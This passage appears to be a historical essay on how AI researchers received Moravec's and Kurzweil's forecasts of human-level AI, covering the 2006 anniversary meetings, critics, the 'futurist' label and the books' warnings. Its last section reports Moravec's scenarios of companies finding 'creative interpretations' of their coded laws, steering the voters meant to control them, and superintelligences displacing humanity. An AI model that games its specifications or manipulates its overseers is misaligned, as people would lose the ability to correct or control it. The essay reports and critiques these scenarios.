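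He was right that programs could learn language from an enormous number of people without waiting for neuroscience, although the successful ones learned mainly from text that people had already written. His alternative weakens McDermott's criticism, since a failure to understand scanned brains would rule out only one way of developing the software. It is also a problem for Kurzweil, who had based his software date on progress in studying the brain. Software developed another way could arrive earlier or later than that date, and the brain-scanning charts can't be used to predict which.

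Goertzel still called the singularity a serious hypothesis, and he thought AGI might be achievable within the lifetimes of people then alive. He preferred the approach of Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist and novelist who had popularized the idea, because Vinge stressed how little anyone could know about what would follow.

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, later made the argument about software again in *MIT Technology Review*. In AI Impacts' reconstruction of his case, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, the software must come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from some way of duplicating brains, or from building something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought that gaining the necessary understanding by 2045 would take a massive acceleration of science. Goertzel's parrots could fit under the last option, for which neuroscientists' slow progress would matter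 least.

### Kurzweil's two talks in July 2006

AI researchers usually date their field from a summer project at Dartmouth College in 1956. For the fiftieth anniversary, the college held a conference called AI@50 from July 13 to 15, 2006. The American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society in the United States, held a separate symposium on July 15 and 16 for its Fellows, members it had honored for their contributions.

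Kurzweil spoke at both meetings under almost the same title. Dartmouth College (2006) scheduled him for half an hour on Friday, July 14, as the only speaker in a session called "The Future of the Future". He spoke at the AAAI meeting on Saturday, July 15. Chao and Aggarwal (2006), in *AAAI Fellows' Symposium*, took notes on that talk under the title "Why We Can Be Confident of Turing Test Capable AI Within a Quarterly Century", where "quarterly" is presumably a slip for "quarter". They called it an invited speech but did not say who invited him. James Hendler and Bruce Buchanan gave the acknowledgments at the end of the symposium, so the invitation may well have come from them or from people working with them.

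Kurzweil began by granting that children still outperformed machines, and that nobody could yet tell a machine how to tie a shoelace. He then argued from trends, saying that the power of information technology, the resolution of brain models and the amount of data about the brain were all doubling every year. To people who said that nobody can predict the future, he replied that particles and molecules move unpredictably but together produce a predictable result.

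The comparison with molecules suits the price of computing, which depends on so many engineers and companies that one firm's failure barely affects the trend. It suits software much less well. If human-level AI still needed a few important ideas, as Brooks suspected, its date depended on unpredictable events that were too few to average out.

Kurzweil also showed the Fellows a new reading machine for the blind. His 1976 machine had needed a flatbed scanner, while this one fitted in the hand and photographed the page. It was a good example of how better hardware could improve a program whose purpose everyone understood.

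Kurzweil spent most of the rest of the talk on how complicated the brain is. He repeated his argument from the small size of the genome, which he now put at 30 to 100 million bytes after compression, and again cited the cerebellum simulation from his book. He conceded that AI had not yet learned much from brain science, and added that engineers could get good results from a model of a brain region without understanding it. That is one possible answer to McDermott, though it works better for an ear or a retina, where engineers know what the output should be, than for the regions that do the reasoning.

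The clearest record of how an audience reacted comes from Dartmouth. Moor (2006), in *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference*, wrote that Kurzweil's claim was "a prediction with which many disagreed". James Moor, a philosopher, had directed the conference and was writing for the AAAI's own magazine. He did not name the people who disagreed or give their reasons. But he did report what the five surviving members of the 1956 project who attended had predicted for the next fifty years:

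- John McCarthy thought human-level AI was likely by 2056 but not assured.
- Ray Solomonoff thought really smart machines were not far off, and that the danger was political, because computing gives individuals and governments power that they can misuse.
- Oliver Selfridge expected computers to do more planning and to incorporate feelings by then, but not to reach human level.
- Trenchard More thought machines were very unlikely ever to match human imagination.
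- Marvin Minsky said that progress needed a few bright researchers pursuing their own ideas, and lamented that too many students were going into business or law.

Only More seems to have doubted that machines could ever reach human-level intelligence. McCarthy had argued with Moravec for thirty years about whether the field was short of computing power or of ideas, yet he gave human-level AI better than even odds within fifty years. Kurzweil's forecast pointed to about 2031, up to 25 years earlier, but he and McCarthy hardly disagreed about whether it was possible.

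Moor was fairly generous. He recalled that Herbert Simon had predicted a computer chess champion within ten years, and that it took forty. Simon was right about the event but wrong about the date. An error of the same proportion would matter to anyone planning around Kurzweil's date, because it would turn his 25 years into 100.

Dartmouth College also thanked a company for lending it an electronic voting system, which the organizers used extensively during the conference. Kurzweil could have mixed a vote at Dartmouth into his later story of a poll at Stanford, though he has described the two meetings separately.

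The notes on Kurzweil's speech include no questions or comments from the audience, so the Fellows' reaction is harder to recover. The next day's discussions show that human-level AI was a respectable subject among them. Stuart Russell reported on whether researchers could design an architecture for human-level intelligence, and Pat Langley on building the integrated systems it would need. Benjamin Kuipers, who had spoken at Indiana in 1999, pointed out that the genetic code is too small to specify all the information the visual cortex needs, so the brain must learn the rest. Kurzweil had used nearly the same fact the day before. Marty Tenenbaum's group discussed a robot with the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the hands of a six-year-old and the social skills of a ten-year-old.

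None of these speakers gave a date in Chao and Aggarwal's notes. They talked about shared tools, test problems and funding, and several said that the field lacked common terms or theories. Tom Mitchell's group wanted a program that would read the web and get better at it every day, but could not agree on how to tell whether it had succeeded. With such questions unsettled, these researchers had good reason to find a forecast for 2031 premature, even though they were working toward the same goal.

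Kurzweil addressed another academic audience later that year when he debated Gelernter (recorded in *Gelernter, Kurzweil debate machine consciousness*). MIT's AI laboratory held the debate to mark seventy years since Alan Turing's paper "On Computable Numbers."

### Aaronson's centuries or millennia

Scott Aaronson, a theorist of quantum computing, thought the singularity was much further off than Kurzweil did. In his blog post *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson (2008) described Kurzweil as a humane idealist and agreed with him about a good deal. He thought people should abolish death and suffering if they could, and saw nothing wrong with using technology to overcome nature. If machines argued for their rights with originality and wit, he wrote, people would have to grant those rights, and Searle's denial that such machines have minds would become a kind of xenophobia. He also joked that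 he would salute machines that made humans obsolete, which brought him closer than Kurzweil usually came to Moravec's claim that machines would displace humans.

Aaronson's main reason for doubting the date came from his own field, theoretical computer science. Theorists can often state a problem clearly and still have no idea how to solve it. They learn to look for an easier question that somebody has to answer first, and to avoid guessing how long the original will take. Aaronson thought "How can we build a human-level AI?" was a problem of this kind. He had also worked on AI himself. He had programmed a robot soccer team at Cornell, where he learned much more about passing a ball than about intelligence, and had begun his graduate work at Berkeley in machine learning. He saw exciting progress in AI, and thought it a mistake to assume that a field must be either failing or about to reach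 its ultimate goal.

This is a good reason to say the date is unknown, but Aaronson went on to guess, "at gunpoint", that human-level AI would take many more centuries or millennia. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was confusing his ignorance of how to build AI with positive knowledge that it was far away. He argued that heavier-than-air flight and atomic energy had looked fifty years off or impossible both a century and five years before they were achieved. Another commenter, Michael Vassar, could think of few goals that people had reached through centuries of steady work and essentially none that had taken millennia.

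Yudkowsky made the stronger argument in this exchange. He was just as critical of Kurzweil's method, because he thought Moore's law was useless for predicting when AI would arrive. But he argued that ignorance should widen the range of possible dates in both directions, to include earlier dates as well as later ones.

Aaronson's other arguments vary in strength. He suspected that by the time anyone could upload a mind, people would have learned something that made uploading seem the wrong goal, just as most forecasts from before 1950 now look quaint. That is plausible for uploading, which depends on a particular picture of the mind, but less so for human-level AI, which people would want because it is useful. He also observed that progress in transportation and energy seemed to have slowed. Kurzweil's law is about information technologies, so this has little bearing on the price of computing,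 though it does count against expecting everything else to speed up too.

He also drew on the Doomsday Argument, which uses probability to estimate how long humanity will last. If people flourish for many more centuries, nearly everyone who ever lives will be born after us, and it would be surprising to find ourselves so near the beginning. Our position would be ordinary if humanity ended soon, so the argument favors an early end. Aaronson treated this only as a check on optimism. Vassar pointed out that it isn't evidence that technology will advance slowly, because advanced nanotechnology and biotechnology could bring about that early end by letting small groups cause human extinction.

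Aaronson's most original objection was to the idea that future machines would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to dogs. Above a certain low threshold, every computer can simulate every other, given enough time and memory. He inferred that a superior intelligence might think ten thousand times as fast as a person, but that people could still follow it in extreme slow motion. This is right in principle but not much help in practice, because someone who tried it would, like the man in Searle's room, spend thousands of years on a second of conversation and perhaps be no wiser at the end.

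### The engineers' magazine

IEEE Spectrum published a special issue on the singularity in June 2008. The magazine's executive editor, Glenn Zorpette, opened it with *Waiting for the Rapture*, which attacks Kurzweil's conclusion that some people already alive will live indefinitely. Zorpette asked why a journalist should question it and answered, "Because we all know it's wrong." That isn't an argument, but he gave better reasons later in the essay, including the believers' weak grasp of neuroscience and predicted dates that conveniently fell within their own lifetimes.

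Zorpette was much less skeptical about machines than his tone suggests. He called the brain "a very powerful and very odd computer" and thought engineers would eventually re-create consciousness, but he objected to the predicted schedule and to uploading. With a few exceptions, he tried to find contributors who had not already taken sides. That makes the issue a better sample of opinion than most collections on the subject, though the editors still chose everyone in it.

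Neuroscientists were the harshest critics. Horgan (2008), in *The consciousness conundrum*, reported that they found the predictions naive. Andy Ross's abridgement of the issue includes several of their opinions. Eric Kandel of Columbia thought nobody had any idea how a brain makes a conscious mind. Gerald Edelman stressed that one neuron may connect to as many as 100,000 others, and that the connections constantly change. Wolf Singer called an imminent singularity science fiction. Steven Rose, a British neurobiologist, suspected that computation also happens inside cells and through hormones, which could raise the brain's total power by many orders of magnitude.

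Kurzweil had an answer to Rose's point about computing power, since on his curves even a millionfold error would delay his forecast by only about fifteen years. He had no such answer to Horgan's point about the neural code, which is how nerve signals carry information. Horgan could do the usual multiplication of a quadrillion connections by ten signals a second and get the same 10^16 operations per second as Kurzweil. But neuroscientists did not know whether the information lay in how often a cell fires, in the exact timing of its signals, or in many cells firing together. Andrew Schwartz, who had trained monkeys to move robotic arms through chips in their brains, said nobody knew how the brain encodes memories. Anyone who wants to upload a person or take an AI's software from the brain has to solve this problem, though someone building AI by another method can ignore it.

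Koch and Tononi (2008), two neuroscientists who specialize in consciousness, thought machines would become conscious "eventually". They held that consciousness depends on integrated information, roughly the information a system generates as a whole beyond what its parts generate separately. A one-megapixel camera sensor can record an astronomical number of patterns, but it has no experience because each of its million light detectors works alone. They gave the cerebellum as a similar case, because damage to it leaves consciousness largely intact and they thought its parts hardly interact. Kurzweil had relied on a model of the cerebellum in both his book and his talk to the Fellows, but their argument makes it a poor stand-in for the rest of the brain if the goal is to copy a conscious mind.

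Koch and Tononi proposed testing a machine for consciousness by having it briefly describe what is happening in a picture. No program came close to passing in 2008. The two expected researchers to build a conscious machine either by copying the mammalian brain or by evolving one. Programs trained on huge collections of images and text now routinely describe pictures, but few people take this as proof that the programs are conscious.

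Other contributors disagreed widely. Brooks repeated that he was himself a machine, and expected people to build machines with human-level intelligence, emotions and even consciousness one day. Hanson, who had questioned Moravec's assumptions in 1998 and was now an economist, described how such technology would transform the economy almost beyond recognition. Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, took the opposite side, under a headline that called the story of the singularity "sweeping, dramatic, simple--and wrong". Richard Jones, a nanotechnology researcher, and Bill Arnold, a semiconductor researcher, explained where they thought believers in the singularity were shortsighted.

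The editors gave Vinge the last word. According to *What we talk about when we talk about singularity*, a post on the blog Rough Type, he described several ways something superhuman might emerge, some of which did not require a single thinking machine. In one, humanity together with its networks and databases becomes effective enough to count as a superhuman being. He acknowledged that the singularity might not happen, but warned readers they would have to put up with enthusiasm for it for a long time.

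Nine years later, IEEE Spectrum asked technologists the question again, including Kurzweil, Brooks and Hanson. It published their replies as *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017).

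## How the two came to be called futurists

In print, Kurzweil is usually called a futurist and Moravec a roboticist, although they made much the same forecast from much the same evidence. A critic can use "futurist" to insult a scientist, but it is also an ordinary job title. By the 1980s the World Future Society had existed for two decades, and writers such as Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock*, were advising companies about the future.

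### The label from 1986 to 2026

McCarthy used the word "futurism" neutrally in *Review of Moravec's Mind Children*, his 1986 report to Harvard University Press. He applied it to the book rather than to Moravec, and recommended publication.

The publisher preferred to sell Moravec's *Mind Children* on his standing as a scientist. The blurb, which appears to be the publisher's own copy, calls him an "internationally renowned roboticist" and compares reading him to hearing Orville Wright lecture on the future of transportation. It also ranks the book among the most engaging and controversial visions of the future "ever written by a serious scholar". That is a compliment only if readers assume that serious scholars don't usually write such things, so the publisher already expected buyers in 1988 to distrust books about the future and wanted them to make an exception for this one.

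Interviewers mostly described Moravec as the publisher had. Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* opened with Moravec's post at Carnegie Mellon and his work on planetary rovers for NASA. Elon University's database of predictions from the 1990s files Moravec's 1995 *Wired* profile under "Predictor: Moravec, Hans". That looks like a standard heading for anyone in the database, and the entry also identifies him as a Carnegie Mellon professor.

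The organizers of the Stanford symposium in 2000 presented both men as computer scientists. At the discussion Weisberg moderated the same year, an audience member suggested to Kurzweil that he was "simply trying to predict" what technology would be available, not how people would live with it. That fairly describes what many futurists do, though the questioner didn't use the word "futurist."

Kurzweil adopted the title himself. For years the standard biography on his website called him one of the world's leading "inventors, thinkers, and futurists" and praised his record of accurate predictions. The title was good advertising for the books and lectures he sold about the future.

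Critics and sympathizers used the word less respectfully. Goertzel's 2007 reply to McDermott contains the phrase "futurist pundits". "Pundits" is a slightly disparaging word for media commentators, and Goertzel, who was trying to build AI himself, may have wanted to keep some distance from such people. But he took the singularity seriously and was defending part of Kurzweil's case, so he was hardly dismissing them. Rennie's 2010 title, *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, was plainly dismissive. By 2024 Science Friday could use "Futurist Ray Kurzweil" in a headline simply to identify him.

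Descriptions of Moravec still vary. A 2026 Huxiu article called him a roboticist and Kurzweil a futurist, and said Moravec's charts had deeply influenced Kurzweil's famous ones. Handley (2026), in *La sorprendente predicción de Hans Moravec sobre la inteligencia artificial*, called Moravec a scientist whose ideas had long seemed too ambitious. Longterm Wiki calls him "a robotics researcher and futurist".

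These are scattered examples, and nobody seems to have counted how often each label appeared. But AI researchers who disliked the forecasts rarely used the word "futurist". They used harsher terms. Dewdney called Kurzweil's book an adolescent fantasy, Hofstadter spoke of rubbish mixed with good ideas, and Brooks wrote of "techno religion". The label came mostly from journalists, editors and Kurzweil himself, which counts against the view that the field used it to expel the two men.

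### Boundary-work

Sociologists use the term "boundary-work" for the kind of expulsion people may have in mind. Thomas Gieryn's *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983) starts from an old philosophical problem, what distinguishes science from everything else. Karl Popper had proposed that a scientific theory must be refutable by evidence. The sociologist Robert Merton had pointed to shared norms, such as organized skepticism. By the 1980s many scholars thought all such attempts had failed, because the proposed features also appeared outside science or were missing from much of what scientists do.

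Gieryn noticed that people draw the line between science and non-science every day anyway. Schools teach chemistry but not alchemy, and the National Science Foundation funds some physicists but no psychics. So he studied how scientists draw it. He defined boundary-work as scientists attributing selected qualities to science, before the public or politicians, to make some other activity look unscientific by comparison. He argued that this helps scientists win authority and jobs, deny both to people they consider pseudoscientists, and keep politicians from interfering in research.

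Gieryn's main example is John Tyndall, a physicist who lectured at the Royal Institution in London in the nineteenth century. Tyndall competed with the church and with engineers for the public's respect. Church leaders called for national days of prayer against cattle plague and cholera, and Tyndall supported a proposal to test this by having the whole country pray for the patients of one hospital and comparing death rates before and after. The experiment never took place. Engineers were rivals because many Victorians believed that practical men had invented the steam engine and the telegraph without help from scientists. Tyndall described science as practical and based on evidence when he argued against the church, but as a search for theory, pursued for its own sake, when he argued against the engineers. Gieryn concluded that science has no single fixed boundary and that scientists redraw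 it to suit the opponent.

Critics of Moravec and Kurzweil could also judge them by either of two standards. Holland told the Stanford audience that the forecasters lacked a theory of intelligence, while the funding agencies of the 1990s wanted scores on shared test data. A forecaster with a chart of computer prices met neither standard, although the two have little to do with each other and plenty of respectable AI research met only one.

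In his essay on raw power, seven years before Gieryn's paper, Moravec accused his colleagues of snobbery about theory and of worrying about funders. In both cases he was accusing them of boundary-work, though he didn't use the term.

According to Huxiu, Moravec himself didn't take neural networks seriously in the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton was developing modern versions of them on the same corridor at Carnegie Mellon. Moravec recalled in 2026 that they had seemed to him a bit like a cargo cult, in which people build a control tower out of bamboo and wait for airplanes to land. He objected that Hinton was imitating a brain he didn't understand. Critics had said nearly the same about Moravec's own attempt to estimate the brain's computing power.

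Some responses to the books fit Gieryn's idea well. Dewdney described Moravec as part of a fringe of 2 percent, which is a claim about who belongs in AI and gives no reason to think Moravec was wrong. The same is true of Zorpette's appeal to what everyone knows and Wolf Singer's dismissal of the singularity as science fiction. Brooks's phrase about religion and Geraci's comparison with the Book of Revelation use the contrast between science and religion that Tyndall had used against the church, although Geraci wanted people to debate the ideas rather than ignore them.

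Few of these people were working in AI. Dewdney had left the field, Zorpette edited a magazine and Singer studied brains. Only Brooks was a leading AI researcher, and in 2002 he had written many pages on what he thought the forecasts left out.

Other responses are hard to explain as boundary-work meant to exclude Moravec and Kurzweil. A confidential report to a university press gave McCarthy an ideal opportunity to keep Moravec out, but he told the editor to publish. Penrose did ask Moravec to separate established science from speculation, but most of his long review argues about whether computation can produce a mind. McDermott answered Kurzweil in AI's leading journal, although a researcher who only wanted to shut him out would have done better to ignore him. The organizers at Stanford did boundary-work to include the two men, by assuring the public that the two books were "not the works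 of crackpots".

Even a clear case of boundary-work would not show that the critics were wrong. Another of Gieryn's examples is the dispute in Edinburgh over phrenology, the practice of judging character from the shape of the skull. The anatomists and philosophers who kept phrenologists out of the university were protecting their own positions, but they were also right about phrenology. Gieryn later extended the idea to disputes over cold fusion and organic farming in *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, and still found no stable test that separates science from everything else. His concept helps explain why a critic might want to draw a boundary around science, but whether the critics drew it in the right place depends on the arguments about hardware and software.

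### Why Kurzweil more than Moravec

A comparison of the two men gives some idea of what attracted the label.

| | Moravec | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Last date he gave for human-level AI in these years | about 2050 | 2029 |
| Uploading | predicted it, but not for himself | predicted it and hoped to benefit |
| Publishers | Harvard, Oxford | MIT Press, then Viking |
| Refereed research | many robotics papers | little |
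| Employer | Carnegie Mellon until 2005 | his own companies; Google from 2012 |
| Usual description | roboticist, sometimes also futurist | futurist or inventor |

How far ahead the two men forecast explains very little about why they were called futurists. Moravec looked further ahead than Kurzweil but got the label less often. At Dartmouth in 2006, McCarthy and the other veterans all made forecasts for 2056, and nobody started calling them futurists.

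In *Interview with Hans Moravec* (1998), a questioner from a robot-book website pointed out that Moravec had put human-level machines forty years away in 1988 and was still putting them forty years away. The questioner asked whether this would be like fusion power, which always seems to be thirty years in the future. Moravec replied that fusion now seemed only ten years away. He said that one type of experimental machine had gone from 1 percent to over 30 percent of the conditions needed for net power since 1995. He was again extrapolating from rapid progress, and the fusion trend proved a poor guide, because ten years later no fusion machine of any type had produced net power.

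Both men predicted uploading, the part of their books that most resembles religion or science fiction, so it doesn't seem to explain the difference in their reputations. Minsky predicted it too, arguing in *Scientific American* in 1994 that people should replace their brains with something more durable, and he kept his reputation as a founder of AI. The difference may be how much each man hoped to be uploaded himself. Kurzweil took supplements to live until the technology arrived, which made Pattie Maes's joke about forecasters' birthdays easier to make about him. Moravec told his 2026 interviewer, in Huxiu's retelling, that even in the 1990s he had never expected to live until anyone could upload him, and that he didn't want it now because it sounded uncomfortable and a bit painful.

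Trade publication may also have mattered. In a review headed *Ray Kurzweil*, the writer Piero Scaruffi called *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), published by a university press, "a serious A.I. book", but he called its 1999 successor, from a commercial press, an exercise in self-glorification. The books also differ in content, however. The first includes essays by leading researchers, while Scaruffi complained that the second showed little knowledge of 1990s AI. Among the work he said Kurzweil had missed were Yann LeCun's convolutional networks and Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's long short-term memory, two neural network designs that later became central to the field. This was a good criticism, because Kurzweil's case was weakest on where the software would come from. Moravec's *Robot* was also published by a university press, Oxford, yet a science-fiction magazine presented it as "nonfiction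 sf".

Neither man's dates had much support in peer-reviewed work. Moravec's fullest account of the calculation appeared in the *Journal of Transhumanism*, which probably few AI researchers read. His papers in the field's own journals were about robots. The 2022 version of Wikipedia's article *Hans Moravec* lists one on combining sensor readings, published in *AI Magazine* in 1988, the same year as *Mind Children*. Such papers gave people grounds to call him a roboticist instead of a futurist, though they don't make a forecast for 2028 any more likely to be true.

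The remaining factor in the table, the two men's positions, seems to explain more than the others, but a job title alone can't be the reason. The press went on calling Kurzweil a futurist after Google, one of the world's main AI companies, hired him in 2012 as a director of engineering to work on getting computers to understand language.

Kurzweil's public activity seems to have mattered more. Moravec gave up forecasting in the early 2000s and went back to working on robots. Kurzweil continued to give talks about the future, graded his own past predictions, and published *The Singularity Is Nearer* in 2024. He has spent decades forecasting and describes himself as a futurist, which can explain why others call him one without any coordinated effort by scientists. Comparing two people isn't enough to separate half a dozen possible causes, but this explanation covers most of the difference.

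### Did the claims fail on their merits?

Perhaps the label "futurist" did not affect how AI researchers received the forecasts. On this view, they looked at the forecasts, found them unconvincing and said why, and the label merely reflected their judgment.

The order of events supports this, because it shows that people could disagree with Moravec without thinking of him as a futurist. McCarthy rejected the raw-power thesis and gave his reasons in 1976, when Moravec was a graduate student who had written no books. He later recommended Moravec for a job.

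The critics also rejected only parts of the forecasts. Thomas Ray and Lanier accepted the hardware predictions, and Brooks agreed that machines could match people. Someone who wanted to exclude an outsider would have little reason to concede these points.

Moravec's credentials didn't protect his forecasts from criticism. He had two decades of experience in robotics and Kurzweil had none, yet Holland's objection about the missing theory applied equally to both, and Hanson asked Moravec much the same question that Thomas Ray later asked Kurzweil. Moravec did get politer reviews, but he doesn't seem to have persuaded many more of his colleagues than Kurzweil did.

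The merits of their forecasts can't fully explain why Moravec and Kurzweil were called futurists. Aaronson's guess of centuries or millennia was in a way bolder than Kurzweil's forecast, and he had less to support it, since he had no curve or calculation pointing to such a date. Yet he wasn't called a futurist for it, and neither was Trenchard More for his pessimism at Dartmouth. Researchers seem to have treated a distant date, or none, as ordinary scientific caution, while expecting special justification for a near one. That habit was understandable after the failures of the 1960s, but "not for centuries" is also a claim about the future and deserved the same scrutiny as "by 2029".

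The field's embarrassment over its early promises gave researchers a motive to distance themselves from new ones. Whether this influenced particular people is hard to establish, because reviewers don't mention worries about their grants. The motive probably led more researchers to ignore Moravec and Kurzweil than to attack them, which would also explain why Geraci found so many people at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute who had never discussed the forecasts.

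### Were they shut out?

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who came to admire Moravec's forecasts, wrote in his questions for the 2026 interview that until a few years earlier "hardly anyone in the world believed your forecasts". He added that to believe them in 1988, a reader had to think the leaders of AI, cognitive science and the philosophy of mind were all completely wrong. This is an exaggeration, because some of the philosophers doubted that machines would be conscious, which has no bearing on when human-level AI would arrive, and McCarthy thought the projections of computer speed were accurate. But Gwern is probably right that few experts planned their work around the forecasts.

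Moravec's forecasts met disbelief, but he still received research funding and held academic posts. In 1998, the year he published his fullest case for human-level machines, he wrote a proposal for a robotic vision system. According to *you robot* (2005), a magazine profile reposted on a blog, DARPA funded it quickly, and he had a working demonstration three and a half years and $970,000 later. Carnegie Mellon kept him as a research professor, and according to the biography on his Carnegie Mellon page, he retained an adjunct post after he left for industry.

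Kurzweil was an outsider, but he received at least as much recognition, and more attention than most working AI researchers ever get from their colleagues. He won Carnegie Mellon's science prize, had speaking slots at both of the 2006 anniversary meetings, and was the subject of two long articles about his book in *Artificial Intelligence*.

Nearly all of this funding and recognition was for work other than the forecasts. DARPA paid for stereo vision, and the prizes were for reading machines and speech recognition. The exceptions were the talks and journal articles, where researchers considered Kurzweil's dates and mostly disagreed with them. When the AAAI wanted advice on AI's long-term future in 2008, it set up a panel of its own researchers. So the two men were respected in or near the field, but their dates had almost no influence on what it did. Some snubs may have gone unrecorded, since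 rejected papers and missing invitations leave few traces, but the known facts suggest indifference much more than exclusion.

Moravec's own explanation for withdrawing from public life is consistent with this. He told his interviewer that he was tired of traveling around persuading people and would rather build the future than predict it, as Huxiu reports. He had not lacked audiences. He had given an enormous number of talks in the 1990s, appeared repeatedly in *Wired* and been on PBS, and he joked crudely about how readily he had accepted invitations to speak.

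The profile in *you robot* quotes Moravec explaining that robots would improve only through a great deal of trial and error, which required an industry of competing companies. For that reason, he and Scott Friedman, a Pittsburgh physician, founded Seegrid in 2003 to make robots that move goods. The profile dates from the time, so his explanation is less likely to have been revised in hindsight. His forecasts also implied this course, since he had always expected human-level machines to grow out of useful commercial robots.

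His account doesn't entirely clear the field of blame for his silence. People get tired of persuading when it isn't working, and twelve years after *Mind Children* he was still making the same case to audiences who mostly found it entertaining. Even if nobody pushed him out, his withdrawal had a considerable effect. Once he stopped talking, Kurzweil was the best-known person making the argument, and he called himself a futurist and promised that people might live forever. Moravec had been the more alarming of the two, because he told anyone who asked that the machines would probably replace us.

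## What happened to the warnings in the books

Moravec predicted that machines would replace people, but he also worked out how people might first live safely among superhuman machines for a few generations. Kurzweil also wrote about danger, but he worried more about what malicious people might do with new technology.

### Moravec's laws for robot companies

Moravec expected companies with no human workers to run the economy by about 2050. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec asked how people could keep such companies working for them, and proposed several safeguards:

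- Only people would vote, so they could protect the company taxes that paid for everyone's pension. Moravec had few qualms about denying the vote to machines cleverer than people, because engineers could build a robot to enjoy serving.
- Each company would have laws in its software. A powerful reasoning program would make the plans, but a much simpler module would rate their outcomes as good or bad. People would write the law into this module, perhaps all of corporate law, with weights to settle conflicts. Moravec compared it to the Three Laws of Robotics, which the novelist Isaac Asimov invented to stop fictional robots from harming people.
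- "Police" clauses would make law-abiding companies act together against a rogue one, by refusing to trade with it or by force. Antitrust clauses would make a company split up when it grew too large.
- Companies could not sell people dangerous powers. Anyone who wanted to become a machine would have to give up their legal status as a human being, accept a severance payment and leave Earth.

Moravec noticed a weakness in the second safeguard. Companies built this way would have "no desire to cheat", he wrote, but they might find "creative interpretations" of their laws, so people would need to spend some time adjusting the wording. AI researchers now call it specification gaming when a system satisfies the letter of its instructions in a way its designers did not want.

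Adjusting the laws works only if people can tell what has gone wrong and agree to fix it. Moravec also expected the companies to study their customers' minds in great detail and steer them with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". Those customers were also the voters who were supposed to control the companies, and he did not explain how they would notice that a company was steering them away from a law it disliked.

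Moravec also expected the safeguards to weaken in space. He thought freely growing superintelligence was "too dangerous for Earth", so his forecast placed it among the asteroids, where abandoned machines would rewrite themselves and the old laws would gradually stop mattering. He suggested that the police clauses might grow into a planetary defense, but he also expected that people who stayed too long on Earth before becoming machines would routinely be eaten, meaning that a faster-growing intelligence would take their matter and energy for its own purposes.

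In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his synopsis of *Robot*, Moravec wrote that the machines could "displace us from existence" rather quickly, and that this alarmed him less than it did many people. He thought "tame" superintelligences could look after humanity for a while, given careful planning, but that the future belonged to the "wild" ones. He believed people should give the wild ones every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

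Moravec had an argument for this besides his fondness for robots. He told Platt that sooner or later an ice age, an incurable disease or a comet would cause a disaster that humans in their present form could not survive. That is a reason to want better technology, and perhaps settlements on other planets, but large comets hit the Earth far less than once a century, so it is a poor reason to hurry toward machines that he expected to end humanity within a century or so.

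### Kurzweil's promise and peril

Kurzweil developed his views on danger largely in reply to Joy, who wanted people to relinquish, or give up, research on technologies that could copy themselves. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, argued that these technologies were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. He added further arguments over the next few years:

- Giving up would cost lives. In Communications of the ACM he asked whether anyone should tell millions of cancer patients that researchers were canceling bioengineered treatments because somebody might misuse the same methods.
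- It would also be "economic suicide" for individuals, companies and nations, as he put it in MIT Technology Review's *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*.
- It would make the danger worse. Chao and Aggarwal noted this point in his 2006 talk to the AAAI Fellows: a ban would drive dangerous work underground and deprive responsible scientists of the tools they needed for defense.

He proposed instead to develop defenses faster than the threats developed. In 2003 he said that defensive technology would grow along with the dangers, and added, "This is a race, and there is no alternative" (Kurzweil Library's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (2003)).

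This makes good sense for engineered diseases, because researchers can work on vaccines without making viruses more dangerous. It is harder to apply to machines that can outthink people. The obvious defense against a hostile superintelligence is another superintelligence, which somebody would first have to know how to control. Kurzweil worried less about this case because he expected people to merge with their machines, leaving no separate group of machines to fear.

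Both men also thought nobody could stop the technology. If they were right, a ban was pointless, but careful design mattered more. Moravec sketched a design, while Kurzweil proposed guidelines and oversight, which were vaguer but closer to what governments might adopt.

### What reviewers did with the danger

Many reviewers passed over these warnings or treated them as entertainment. Kirkus Reviews (1988) assured readers of *Mind Children* that "the robots won't take over" and that Moravec had chosen symbiosis instead. But Moravec wrote in the book of a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny". The New Atlantis essay *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* later opened with that line.

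*Robot* was harder to misread. Moravec's web page *Book Reviews of ROBOT* lists eighteen reviews of it. Booklist (1998) called him "quite sanguine about the prospect" of machine intelligence. The Futurist (1999), a forecasting magazine, promised its readers a "long, idyllic retirement" and mentioned that the robots might keep them as pets. The publisher's synopsis, which the bookseller Blackwell's reproduces, could have given readers much the same impression. It says that robots will supplant us but that "his is not a bleak vision".

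In *Progress in Robotics*, a review of *Robot* for applied mathematicians, the consultant James Case (2000) took the danger of mass unemployment very seriously. He thought that most workers might be unemployable at any wage within forty years, and that Moravec was among the very few who had seen this coming. Moravec expected robots to take the least skilled jobs first and work upward, but Case observed that computers were already removing jobs from the middle, such as those of managers and skilled production workers. But he wrote only that it was "anyone's guess" how robots that design their own successors would look and act.

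Some reviewers saw the larger danger. Waldrop, Leithauser and Penrose had worried about the future described in *Mind Children*, and Weizenbaum had compared it to genocide. Platt quotes another reviewer, Poovan Murugesan, who accused Moravec of "irresponsible optimism". The essay in The New Atlantis is subtitled "On the project to make human beings extinct". These critics objected to Moravec's attitude but did not address his proposals. Only Platt seems to have asked in print whether the police clauses would work, and he got Moravec to admit that the system was unstable.

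Joy took up the books' warnings more than any other reader. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) traced his unease to autumn 1998, when he met Kurzweil in the hotel bar at the Telecosm conference. Kurzweil wanted to share his excitement, but he also gave Joy material for one of the best-known warnings of the period.

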